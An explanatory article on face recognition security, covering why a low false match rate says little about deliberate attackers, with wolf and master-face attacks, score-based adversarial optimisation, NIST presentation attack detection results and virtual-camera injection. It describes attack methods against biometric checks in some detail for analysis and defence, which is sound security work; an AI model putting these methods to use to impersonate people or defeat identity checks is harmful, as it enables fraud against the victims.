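The few identical pairs that the algorithms told apart included twins with differently shaped faces and twins wearing hats. A handful of less accurate algorithms had low false match rates on identical twins, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin. Algorithms that did better on ordinary mugshots were no better at telling same-sex twins apart.

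Identical twins made up 90.5% of the festival images and fraternal twins of different sexes only 2.8%, so the figures for fraternal twins are less certain. The festival test also used photographs taken on the same day, and a longer gap might have lowered some scores. Scores fell somewhat in older age groups as the twins' faces became less alike, but generally stayed above the threshold.

Identical twins score about as high as two photographs of one person, so raising the threshold is not a practical solution. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using skin texture instead, such as the pattern of pores. They mention an algorithm patented in 2004 that could tell twins apart this way, given at least 120 pixels between the eyes. But many current systems shrink the picture before analysing it, which removes this detail.

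Identical twins barely affect an ordinary FMR because so few of the compared pairs are twins. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the US have an identical twin. Comparing 100,000 people with one another takes about five billion comparisons. Even if every twin's sibling also took part, only 350 of those comparisons would be between identical twins. At an FMR of one in a million, about 5,000 of the comparisons would be false matches, so identical twins could account for at most 7% of them.

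There is less evidence about other siblings. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone unlocking system, but warns that the chance of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The warning, which Grother quotes, does not include a rate. Fraternal twins are a useful comparison because, like other siblings, they share about half their genes. Same-sex siblings are probably accepted less often than same-sex fraternal twins (78% to 85%), because they differ in age, but much more often than strangers.

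Unrelated people who look unusually alike are presumably accepted as each other much more often than the group average. The group figures don't show how much more often, because they average over everyone in the group.

### Can a few people cause most false matches?

People also differ within each group. In a 1998 analysis of speaker recognition, George Doddington and colleagues sorted users into four classes. Sheep are ordinary users the system handles well, and goats are people it often fails to recognise. Lambs are easy to imitate, so the system often accepts other people in their place. Wolves are people the system often accepts as someone else.

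In face verification, lambs and wolves tend to be the same people, whereas in speaker recognition they can be different. The cosine similarity of two face templates doesn't depend on which one is the reference, so someone whose template lies unusually close to many others is a lamb when enrolled and a wolf when claiming to be somebody else.

A hypothetical test compares each of 1,000 people with everyone else, which makes 499,500 pairs. Ten of the people have faces that are easily confused with others. The matcher accepts one in 100 of the pairs that include at least one of these ten people, and one in 100,000 of the rest.

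| Pairs | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten | 9,945 | 99.5 |
| Neither of the ten | 489,555 | 4.9 |
| All | 499,500 | 104.3 |

The overall FMR is about one in 4,800, but no pair has that rate. The ten people are 1% of the population but are involved in 95% of the false matches. An impostor who claims to be one of them has a one in 100 chance of being accepted, which is 48 times the quoted rate. If none of the ten had taken part in the test, the measured FMR would have been one in 100,000, and the tester would have had no sign of the problem.

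Someone who wants to be accepted as another person can exploit all these differences without altering an image. The simplest way is to find an accomplice who resembles the victim. If each candidate has an independent chance p of matching the victim, the chance that at least one of N candidates matches is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the system accepts one impostor in a million, an attacker would need about 693,000 candidates for an even chance of success. At the rate of one in 1,550 for young Ghanaian men, the attacker would need about 1,070 candidates of the same age, sex and origin, and at one in 72, only 50. A victim's identical twin would almost certainly be accepted.

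An attacker who doesn't mind whose account it is can also choose a victim whose face is easy to match. The attacker still has to find out which pairs match, and can't learn that from the group rates alone. But a check for masks or screens would not stop the chosen accomplice, whose face is live and unaltered.

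## Why does a low false match rate not limit a deliberate attacker?

An attacker who finds a look-alike accomplice still presents a real, unaltered face, but most attackers have other options. They can hold up a photograph of the victim, change their own appearance or compute an image to fool the system. They need only one input that works, and testers include none of these when they measure the false match rate (FMR).

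### How can the average be tiny and the maximum large?

Let S(x, v) be the similarity score between an input x and the stored reference of person v, and let T be the threshold. If X is a photograph of a random stranger and V is a random enrolled person, then:

FMR(T) = P[S(X, V) ≥ T]

A targeted attacker has one victim, v, and a set A of inputs that they can produce and get into the system. A successful input exists if:

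max S(x, v) ≥ T, taken over all x in A

Suppose the matcher accepts exactly one image in a set of a million as the victim. An attacker who picks an image at random has a one in a million chance of being accepted, but one who can work out which image it is will succeed every time, with the same matcher and threshold.

A low FMR limits how common strong impostors are, but not how strong the best one can be. If the FMR is one in a million, at most one person in 10,000 can have a face that the matcher matches to at least 1% of enrolled people, because a larger share would push the average above one in a million. One of those faces could still match everyone. The FMR also covers only the kind of input that testers sampled. If the matcher accepted some artificial pattern as every person on file, the measured FMR would stay the same, because nobody in the test looks like that pattern.

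### What is the wolf attack probability?

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed a measure that lies between the stranger's average and the targeted attacker's maximum. They extended the word "wolf" from people to any input, natural or artificial, that the system accepts as more than one person. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the highest average acceptance that any single input achieves:

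WAP = max over inputs x of (average over enrolled people v of P[the system accepts x as v])

The three measures differ in how much the attacker may choose:

| Measure | Input | Enrolled person |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | average over ordinary people | average |
| WAP | the one best input for everybody | average |
| Best targeted attack | the best input for each victim | average |

Each measure is at least as large as the one above it, provided the attacker's options include ordinary faces.

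Une and colleagues first applied the idea to a fingerprint matcher that counts minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. It accepted a print if at least 25 minutiae matched the stored ones in position and direction. Ratha and colleagues had estimated in 2001 that a random forged print with 40 minutiae had a 2^−80 chance, or about one in 10^24, of matching a stored print with 40.

That estimate assumed that a forger would use a realistic number of minutiae. The matcher allowed 400 possible positions, so Une and colleagues put a minutia in every one. All 40 stored positions then agreed, and only the directions were left to chance. With four possible directions, at least 25 of the 40 directions agree about once in two million tries (2^−21). With a threshold of ten minutiae, the same print matched more than half of all templates.

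Ratha and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that a system could easily spot and reject a print with far too many minutiae. This defence is reasonable, but it is a separate check, and a low FMR doesn't show that a system has one.

A finger-vein matcher did even worse. It labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted a mismatch only where one image had vein and the other had background. An image made entirely of ambiguous pixels therefore had no mismatches with anybody, and the matcher accepted it as every enrolled person at every threshold. The matcher's WAP was 1, whatever its false match rate. Une and colleagues found this "universal wolf" only in the matching step, and did not find anything to put in front of the sensor that would produce such an image.

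### Do modern face matchers have wolves?

*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Yamagishi, Echizen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to faces. A "master face" is a realistic computer-generated face made to match as many people as possible. According to Paik and colleagues, later studies found that these early master faces worked only on outdated models and did no better than random faces on modern ones.

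Paik and colleagues then found a more effective attack. Many organisations use a commercial face matching service, and an attacker can open an account with the same service. The attacker can compare their own pictures there to learn how the service arranges faces in its template space, then look for a few faces that together lie close to as many people as possible. The attacker needs no photograph of the victim, and the system under attack returns only accept or reject.

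They tested this against Amazon's service and several open models, including one called ElasticFace. These are the chances of being accepted within five attempts as someone in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs:

| Target | FMR | Five random faces | Five master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 |
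| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 |

Random faces succeed at about five times the FMR, as expected from five attempts. Master faces do up to 9.5 times better than random faces, but this largest ratio is uncertain because it rests on very few matches. Even if all 13,233 photographs in the collection had been targets, the 0.076% success rate behind it would represent only ten photographs.

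The results also give a lower limit for WAP. If five faces together match 0.441% of the targets, at least one of the five must match 0.088% or more, about nine times the FMR. The true maximum could be much higher, since nobody has searched every possible image. But these results show no sign of anything like the universal wolf in the finger-vein matcher.

An operator can use the wolf attack probability (WAP) to limit the chance of success for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. If the system allows Q attempts and answers only "accept" or "reject", such an attacker succeeds with a probability of at most Q × WAP. This limit no longer holds if the system also returns similarity scores, because the attacker can learn something about the victim's template from each score.

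*Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) shows how to design a matcher with a low wolf attack probability (WAP). A fixed threshold treats every input alike, although some inputs score high against nearly everybody. The paper proposes setting a separate threshold for each input, strict enough that the input matches less than a chosen share δ of the population on average, which keeps WAP below δ.

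The proof assumes that the matcher has the exact distribution of scores for every possible input, which no real system has. A system could estimate this distribution by comparing each new picture with a large set of strangers before comparing it with the claimed record. This would catch a face that matches many people, but not an image made to match one victim, because that image need not resemble anybody else.

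### When is the matcher right and when is it wrong?

Targeted attacks exploit two kinds of failure. In the first, the attacker presents a copy of the victim's face, such as a photograph held up to the camera. The matcher correctly reports that both images show the same person, and the mistake is to assume that this person is in front of the camera.

Better matching can't correct that mistake. If the copy is as good as a normal picture of the victim, the matcher accepts it about as often as it accepts the victim. An algorithm with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.2% would accept about 99.8% of such copies. Making the algorithm more tolerant of blur or bad light could even help the attacker, because a poor copy would then match more often.

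In the other kind of failure, the input exploits errors in the model, so the matcher wrongly matches two images that a person would not think showed the same face. The master faces that Paik and colleagues made for Amazon's service look like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnicities. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) built faces that look unlike their victims but sometimes get a higher match score than a second genuine photograph of the victim.

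Better models could reduce false matches on attack images, but a lower false match rate in a controlled test wouldn't prove that they had. Testers would have to include attack images to measure the improvement, and new attacks would still produce images that the test lacked.

An attacker who copies a face must first have a picture of it, whereas a wolf attack needs nothing from the victim, as Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues point out in *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*. Some attacks combine the two, for instance by using make-up to reproduce a few of the victim's features and relying on the model's errors to complete the match.

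### How far is an attacker from being accepted?

An attacker can cause a false match because the system accepts templates far from the victim's. Suppose a model's templates have 512 numbers, a common length, and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.4. The accepted templates then form a cap on the sphere of possible templates, centred on the victim's template and extending 66 degrees in every direction.

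If templates were spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the chance that a random one falls inside the cap would be approximately:

P ≈ (1 − T²)^((d − 1)/2) ÷ (T × √(2πd))

For templates with d = 512 dimensions and a cosine similarity threshold of T = 0.4, the probability that a random template matches a given enrolled one is about 2 × 10^−21. Even with everyone on Earth enrolled, a random template would almost certainly match nobody.

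Real face templates are much less evenly spread. Templates of people who look alike cluster together, and large parts of the sphere are almost empty. If a threshold of 0.4 gives an FMR of one in a million, the matcher behaves, for random strangers, as if its templates were spread evenly in only about 130 dimensions. This "effective dimension" only summarizes the clustering, and it changes with the threshold.

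A threshold of 0.4 is plausible but only illustrative. For one open model, Paik and colleagues measured thresholds of 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30 at false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Extending that trend gives about 0.36 at one in a million. Kim and colleagues estimated 0.54 at that rate for what appears to be the same model, using a different collection of photographs. Each of their samples had about 8.4 million pairs, so the threshold depended on only the eight or so highest scores, and a few wrong labels could have raised it considerably.

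Now consider an attacker whose template is at 90 degrees to the victim's, as a typical stranger's is. The edge of the cap is 66 degrees from the victim, so the attacker has to move the template by only 24 degrees. If a is the attacker's original template and v is the victim's, the nearest accepted template is:

0.92a + 0.40v

Its similarity to the attacker's original template is 0.92, and its similarity to the victim's is only 0.40, so the attack doesn't require a close match to the victim.

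Turning a template by 24 degrees in a random direction typically changes its similarity to the victim by only about 0.02, up or down. Turning it straight towards the victim raises the similarity by 0.4, about 23 times as much (the square root of 512). A random stranger therefore almost never falls inside the cap, but an attacker who knows which direction to turn the template may need only a small change to get there.

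### Why can optimisation find accepted images?

An attacker changes the template indirectly, by changing the picture, and the geometry alone doesn't guarantee that some picture will move the template in the right direction. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation to make a model give a wrong answer, explains why one often does. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013, after finding that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object.

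Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation the following year. Over a small enough range, a model's score responds almost linearly to changes in the picture. If δ_i is the change to the i-th colour value and g_i is the amount by which the score rises per unit of that change, then:

new score ≈ old score + Σ g_i × δ_i

If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to raise every value with a positive g_i by ε and lower every other value by ε. The small effects then add up to ε × Σ|g_i|. With random changes of the same size, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is ε × √(Σg_i²).

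A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If the score is equally sensitive to all of them, the chosen change has 194 times the effect of the random one (the square root of 37,632). Real models are more sensitive to some pixels than others, so the ratio is smaller but still large. A matcher can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail on a chosen pattern that is no stronger than the noise.

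Real models are not linear over larger changes to an image, so an attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the best direction after each one. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it teaches the model to separate photographs of real people, which do not include the altered images.

### What does the attacker want, know and control?

How easily an attacker can find the right direction depends on what they know. With white-box access, which means knowing the model's internals, they can calculate it. With black-box access, they see only outputs. If those include scores, the attacker can estimate the direction from how the scores change. A bare "reject" gives them far less information. They can also optimise an image on a different model and hope that it works on the target.

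An attack success rate is meaningful only for an attacker with a stated goal, knowledge and access. The attacker might aim to pass as one particular person or as anyone on file. They might know the model, the victim's face, both or neither. Access covers what they can submit, how often, and what the system returns.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | What governs success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a found phone | none | own face, a few attempts | FMR × attempts |
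| Wolf attacker (Une and colleagues) | the algorithm, but not the victim's face | any input | WAP |
| Master-face attacker (Paik and colleagues) | which service the system uses | 5 to 30 attempts, accept or reject only | how many people the chosen faces cover |
| Someone with the victim's photograph | the victim's face | a way to present or submit the copy | FNMR, and checks other than matching |
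| Score-based attacker (Kim and colleagues) | a model of their own | up to 100 scores against the victim's record | how closely their model resembles the target |

In the experiments behind the third and fifth rows, the researchers submitted image files directly, so they did not have to get a printed face or a mask past a camera.

### Are most impostors too limited for this to matter?

The best objection to this argument is that real attackers are much weaker than the ones in research papers, and Paik and colleagues make it well themselves. An ordinary user of a face recognition system can't see its scores, doesn't know which model it uses and gets only a few attempts. Most published attacks can't start under those conditions, so many people treat the zero-effort impostor as the realistic threat.

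A low false match rate (FMR) is enough protection for some uses. It describes attempts by someone who, for example, finds a phone on a bus and tries their own face. If the FMR is one in a million and the phone allows five attempts, that person has about a one in 200,000 chance of getting in. Even if master faces multiplied that chance by 9.5, as they did in the attacker's best case against ElasticFace, it would be only about one in 21,000.

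But the objection holds only if the thief can't get a picture of the victim, and faces are much less secret than passwords. Many people have published photographs of themselves under their own names, so a thief who knows whose phone it is may be able to find one.

The objection also overlooks how little it takes for deliberate attacks to dominate the total. If a share a of impostor attempts are attacks with success rate s, and the rest are zero-effort, then:

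overall acceptance = (1 − a) × FMR + a × s

Suppose that 0.1% of impostor attempts are attacks and that 10% of those succeed. With an FMR of one in a million, the overall rate is:

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000101

If a system has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, and one impostor attempt in 1,000 is an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, the overall false acceptance rate is about one in 10,000. That is about 100 times the FMR, even though the other 999 impostors make no effort to fool the system. Reducing the FMR to one in 100 million would lower the overall rate by only about 1%. Even if attacks made up only one impostor attempt in 100,000, they would account for about half of the false acceptances.

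The share of impostor attempts that are attacks, a, depends on where the system is used, and no laboratory test can measure it. Someone who picks up a lost phone may not be trying to break into it, but someone who applies for a bank account with a stranger's passport almost always intends fraud. In a remote identity check, nearly every impostor is an attacker, so a is close to 1 and the overall rate is close to s, the success rate of attacks. The share can also grow, because a method that works will attract more attackers.

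Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines the false acceptance rate in terms of randomly chosen incorrect inputs and warns that it doesn't show how well a model resists targeted attacks. With Android 8.1, Google (2018) therefore introduced one acceptance rate for replayed copies of the owner, such as a voice recording, and another for people who imitate the owner. The FIDO Alliance addressed the same confusion in April 2017 by replacing "active impostor attempt" with "zero-effort impostor attempt" in its draft requirements.

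### What does a higher threshold achieve?

Raising the threshold greatly reduces false matches between strangers. In the 130-dimensional model, moving it from 0.40 to 0.55 reduces the chance of a random match from one in a million to about five in a trillion, a factor of roughly 200,000. The reduction is smaller in real matchers because relatives and look-alikes score far higher than the model predicts.

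The same change makes a much smaller difference to an attacker who can steer the template. The cap shrinks from 66 to 57 degrees, so the attacker has to move the template 33 degrees instead of 24. This means raising the score by 0.55 instead of 0.40, which is 38% more. A stranger's chance of matching falls roughly exponentially with the square of the threshold, while the gain an attacker needs rises only in proportion to the threshold.

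How much a stricter threshold helps depends on the attack. Against ElasticFace, 30 master faces matched 12.1% of the people in the photograph collection at an FMR of one in 1,000, but only 0.21% at one in 100,000. The stricter threshold cut the FMR a hundredfold and the attack's success 57-fold, so it is a good defence against attackers who know nothing about the victim.

Raising the match threshold is less effective against attackers who receive similarity scores. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier score-based attack almost never succeeded at the strict threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, but their own attack usually succeeded. A higher threshold does not stop a faithful copy of the victim's face until it is high enough to reject the victim too.

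Each increase in the match threshold causes more legitimate users to be rejected. On a set of photographs taken many years apart, ElasticFace rejected 3.1% of genuine pairs at the threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 6.3% at the threshold for one in 100,000. Withholding the scores doesn't inconvenience legitimate users, and it denies a score-based attacker the information required for the attack. But Kim and colleagues warn that it isn't a complete defence, because developers and other insiders may still be able to see the scores.

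## What happens when an attacker presents a copy of the victim's face?

A copy of the victim's face can reach the matcher in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a printed photograph or a screen up to the camera, or wears a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data, so nothing has to be in front of the lens.

A matcher is working correctly when it accepts a good copy, so protection has to come from other checks. Software that detects paper or silicone may do nothing against an injected video, so each type of attack needs its own defence.

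### How can a system tell a live face from an artefact?

Presentation attack detection (PAD) relies on physical differences between a live face and imitations of one. The usual cues in a single picture are texture, colour and frequency, according to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Paper and glass reflect light differently from skin, and printers and screens reproduce a narrower range of colours. Printer dots and screen pixels also form fine, regular patterns, which stand out when software separates a picture's fine detail from its coarse detail. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn such cues from labelled pictures of live faces and attacks.

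Another cue is depth, since a photograph is flat but a real nose is closer to the camera than the ears. Some phones measure depth with extra sensors, for example by timing reflected light. A depth check works well against prints and screens but may fail against a mask, which has the shape of a face.

Motion helps for a similar reason. When a real head turns, the nose moves across the cheek behind it, but a tilted photograph moves as one flat sheet. A video of the victim also contains natural movement, so some systems ask the user to make a particular movement, such as blinking or turning their head. A recording is unlikely to show the right response at the right moment. Software that alters a face live can get past this, because the attacker makes the movement while the software replaces their face with the victim's.

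Passive PAD has to detect a copy of a face from the finished picture or video alone. This is sometimes the only option, for example when a shop takes a passport photograph with an ordinary camera and sends it to the passport office.

### What do APCER, BPCER and IAPAR measure?

A PAD check can make two kinds of error, and each has a rate:

APCER = attacks classified as genuine ÷ all attacks

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

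APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Like the two matching error rates, they depend on a threshold, and moving it to lower one rate usually raises the other.

Neither rate involves the matcher. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the complete system and is the share of attempts to pass as someone else that end in acceptance. To count, an attack has to get past PAD and also match the victim. For a single attempt with a usable picture:

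IAPAR = APCER × share of undetected attacks that match

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts with good photographs of the victims. PAD misses 50 of them, and the matcher accepts 48 of those 50, so APCER is 5% and IAPAR is 4.8%. If the tester used crude masks instead, PAD might again miss 50, but the matcher might accept only five, for an IAPAR of 0.5%. The system would be the same, but its IAPAR would be lower because the masks were poorer copies. An IAPAR is therefore informative only if the tester has checked that the copies match the victims.

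PAD also rejects some legitimate users. Adding a check with a BPCER of 1% to a matcher with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.2% raises the share of genuine attempts rejected to about 1.2%.

### How well did PAD software do in NIST's test?

NIST ran its first test of presentation attack detection (PAD) in early 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 passive, software-only algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran the algorithms on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks of nine types, and the developers did not have access to the images.

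NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, using five of the nine types of attack. It repeated the print and screen attacks with another 1,417 images that showed a closer view. Developers also entered 27 of the algorithms in a test of evasion, where someone tries not to be recognised.

NIST originally planned to keep every attack type secret so that developers would not tune their software to particular ones. It later named the types that several developers' software had detected well. Two of these were impersonation attacks, one using photographs shown on paper or a tablet and the other using flexible silicone masks that cover the whole head. NIST still identifies the other three impersonation types only by number, although all of them are publicly documented.

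Each algorithm gave every image a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). NIST first set the threshold so that each algorithm rejected 1% of genuine images, and counted the attacks it missed. This suits a border gate, where attacks are rare and false alarms cause queues. NIST then set the threshold so that each algorithm missed 1% of attacks, and counted the genuine images it rejected. This suits a bank that expects fraud.

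These are the results for single images. The medians come from the full results for all 82 algorithms.

| Attack | Images | APCER at 1% BPCER, best | APCER at 1% BPCER, median | BPCER at 1% APCER, best | BPCER at 1% APCER, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 40% | 0.01% | 14% |
| Print or screen, edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 41% | 0.6% | 54% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 82–83% | 0.03% | 66% |
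| Type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 89% | 1.2% | 80% |
| Type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 90% | 6.9% | 92% |
| Type 4 | 619 | 13% | 92% | 20% | 93% |

Four algorithms caught all the prints and screens with visible edges, but the median algorithm missed 40% of them. For the three unnamed attack types, the median algorithm missed about nine in ten attacks.

Some of the worst results partly reflect how NIST scored failures. If an algorithm did not process an image, NIST counted the image as a certain attack. Because iproov-000 did not process 1.6% of genuine images, no threshold could bring its BPCER down to 1%, and its APCER at 1% BPCER was therefore scored as 100% for every attack type. By the other measure, it had the best result on type 1. A buyer should look at both columns before dismissing an algorithm.

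By the rule of three, finding no misses in 207 silicone mask images is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, or more if the same few masks appear repeatedly. For the 1,417 prints and screens, also with no misses, the upper limit is about 0.2%, which is still 2,000 times the one-in-a-million rate that matchers are rated at.

Ngan and colleagues write that only a small percentage of the algorithms in the NIST test showed notable detection capabilities. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded that the best software could give businesses confidence that they were catching most spoof attempts. That is fair for the best algorithms and the simplest attacks, but the first finding better describes the test as a whole.

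### How much does it help to combine algorithms?

Ngan and colleagues also combined four of the more accurate algorithms by adding their scores for each image. The next table shows how many attacks each algorithm and the combination missed at a BPCER of 1%. The threshold for this rate depends only on genuine images, so each algorithm has the same threshold across its row.

| Algorithm | Print or screen | Same, edges out of view | Silicone mask | Type 1 | Type 4 | Type 7 |
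|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idrnd-001 | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 42% | 42% |
| kakao-001 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 49% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| stcon-001 | 1.5% | 6% | 0% | 13% | 19% | 72% |
| cyberlink-002 | 1.6% | 60% | 1% | 18% | 13% | 1.2% |
| All four combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 0.6% |

The combination did at least as well as the best single algorithm on every attack, and on type 1 it cut misses from 7% to 0.4%. This may be because the algorithms have different weaknesses, so a confident score from one can outweigh a wrong score from another. Type 7, for example, got past stcon-001 72% of the time but past cyberlink-002 only 1.2% of the time.

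NIST chose these four because they had done well on the same images, so a new test would probably show a smaller gain. Combining algorithms doesn't always help. In the evasion test, a different group of four missed 15% of prints and screens whose edges were out of view, while the best single algorithm missed 6%. Combining algorithms is also slow, since the four in the table would take about 11 seconds per image if run one after another on NIST's server.

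Video sometimes helps as well. NIST had 79 impersonation videos, each with a still from the same session. With missed attacks held to 1%, kasikornlabs-000 rejected 19% of genuine people with stills and 2% with video. But with false alarms held to 1%, kakao-001 missed 1% of attacks with stills and 4% with video, a difference of only two or three videos.

The results for evasion were generally worse. At a BPCER of 1%, the best evasion algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks, while the best impersonation algorithm missed 13%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the two functions may target different kinds of attack. They also compared false alarms by race and sex and found no obvious trend against any one group.

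### Why do PAD error rates hold only for the attacks tested?

Like a false match rate (FMR), an APCER covers only what testers happened to sample, in this case the attacks they made. If a share w_k of attacks are of type k, the overall rate is:

APCER = Σ w_k × APCER_k

For an attacker who knows which type works best, the relevant error rate is the largest APCER_k, not this average. The attacker may also use a type that nobody tested.

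How often the algorithm idrnd-001 misses an attack depends heavily on the type of attack. A tester who tried only prints, screens and silicone masks would report that it missed between 0% and 2% of attacks. At the same threshold, an attacker using type 4 or type 7 would get past it 42% of the time.

An operator could make the threshold stricter until the software missed no more than 1% of attacks of any tested type. The published results show that, for at least one type, every algorithm used alone would then have to reject 37% or more of genuine images. The combination of four algorithms would have to reject about 16%. The much lower figures in the first table are possible only because NIST set a new threshold for each attack type, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which type an attacker will use.

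Small changes to a familiar attack can also make it harder to detect. When the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it were out of view, cyberlink-002 missed 60% of prints and screens, up from 1.6%, and alice-001 missed 22%, up from none. These algorithms had probably learned to rely at least partly on the edges or hands, which an attacker can hide by moving closer to the camera.

Academic research has found the same weakness. Detectors tend to do well on new pictures from the dataset they were trained on, and much worse on pictures from a different one. In *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), accuracy fell to between 35% and 70% in most tests on another dataset. Random guessing would give 50% if half the pictures were attacks. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes the drop to differences in cameras and lighting, among other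 things. A network that has seen attacks from only one camera may learn features of that camera's images instead of the signs of an attack.

More recent detectors seem to cope better. The detector in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) had an average half total error rate (the mean of the rates for missed attacks and false alarms) of 3.74% across four datasets. Researchers usually run this test by training on three of the datasets and testing on the fourth, which is easier than training on only one. The four datasets are standard in the field, and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) also uses them. They consist mainly of print and screen attacks, so a low error on them shows that a detector can handle a new camera but is little evidence that it can handle a new kind of attack.

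A better test is to leave one type of attack out of the training data and check whether the detector catches it. On a dataset with a wider range of attacks, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* reports an average error of 3.36% for unseen types, the lowest among the methods it compares. But the standard deviation across types was 4.28%. Error rates can't be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one type had an error above 8%, and an attacker would choose that type.

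Even this test includes only attacks that have already been collected. New ones keep appearing, and *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) added a dataset of another kind of mask. Training on each new attack is worthwhile because it makes that attack harder to use, but it can't produce an error rate that applies to the next new attack.

### Why can PAD miss an injected image?

In an injection attack, there may be no artefact to find. Suppose the attacker feeds a video that the victim once recorded of themselves straight into the system. The video shows real skin, and the shadows and movements come from a real head. A flawless PAD algorithm would correctly classify the face as live, but the system would be wrong to treat the video as one the camera had just recorded.

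*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two common forms of the attack. Both use a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as a physical camera. In the first, the virtual camera supplies images or video prepared in advance. In the second, a real camera films the attacker, and software replaces their face with the victim's before passing the video on. This is called a face swap, which is one kind of deepfake (an image or video in which software has created or altered a face).

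At a conference in 2026, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, listed three points where an attacker can inject fake data: in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way from the app to the remote server (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). Some methods are much less effective than others. Allgrove said that imitating a whole phone in software mostly fails against systems that check for injection.

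Allgrove added that vendors disagree about which parts of this route they are responsible for. Some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it. A bank that buys its face check and its app from different companies could therefore have a gap that neither company has tested.

Ngan and colleagues left injection out of their NIST test. They warn that it is a particular concern on personal devices, where a virtual camera is not easy to tell from a physical one. An app on someone's own phone or laptop runs on equipment that the attacker may control. At a border gate, the agency owns the camera and the cable, so injection is much harder.

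### How can a system detect injection?

One approach is to look for signs of a virtual camera, and *Virtual camera detection* reports that its method does this effectively. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the face is, which is an advantage as deepfakes improve. But it can miss an attacker who replaces the data between the app and the server, because the app may have been using an ordinary camera.

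Device attestation is meant to verify that the phone and the app are genuine. Secure hardware in the phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the device's state, such as whether the operating system and the app are unmodified. The server checks the signature before it accepts any picture from the phone. Someone who has altered the app or is imitating a phone in software should be unable to produce a valid statement.

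Signed capture applies the same idea to the picture. A trusted component signs the image data as soon as the camera produces it, together with a fresh random number from the server. The server can then detect data that was changed after signing, because the signature no longer matches, and old recordings, because they contain the wrong random number. An attacker who can alter the data before it is signed still gets a valid signature on a false picture.

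A signature also doesn't show what was in front of the lens, since a camera will sign a picture of a photograph just as it signs a picture of a person. Signed capture complements PAD because it forces the attacker back to holding something up to the camera, where PAD may catch it. Both methods need hardware that an ordinary webcam may not have, and an operator that refuses every device without it will turn away some genuine customers.

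A third approach uses light that the attacker can't predict. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described one version at the same conference. The user's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the camera records their reflections in the user's eyes. The system then checks that the reflections show the same shapes in the same order.

This works well against recordings for a simple reason. If the system shows n shapes and picks each one at random from k possibilities, an old video has the right sequence with a probability of:

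1 ÷ kⁿ

With four shapes and eight possibilities for each, the chance is one in 4,096. Unlike an APCER, this figure doesn't depend on a sample of past attacks. But it holds only if the system reads the reflections correctly and the attacker can't react to the shapes. Software that can see the shapes and draw matching reflections in real time could still pass.

Schuckers said that the method "really raises the bar", and it does make the attack harder, because the attacker's software has to reproduce the reflections as well as the face, with very little delay. But Biometric Update gives no error rates for it, so it's unclear how often the method would stop a good live face swap, or how often it would reject people whose glasses or lighting spoil the reflection.

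### Are deepfakes the main danger?

Klare's slides describe injection as the biggest threat to remote identity checks. An attacker can inject either a deepfake or a real, publicly available picture of the victim, and Klare calls the real picture "much worse".

He doesn't give his reasons on the slide, but there are good ones. A deepfake may contain small errors that give it away, and it may not resemble the victim closely enough to match. An authentic photograph has neither problem. A deepfake detector should pass it because it isn't a deepfake, and taking a photograph requires no skill.

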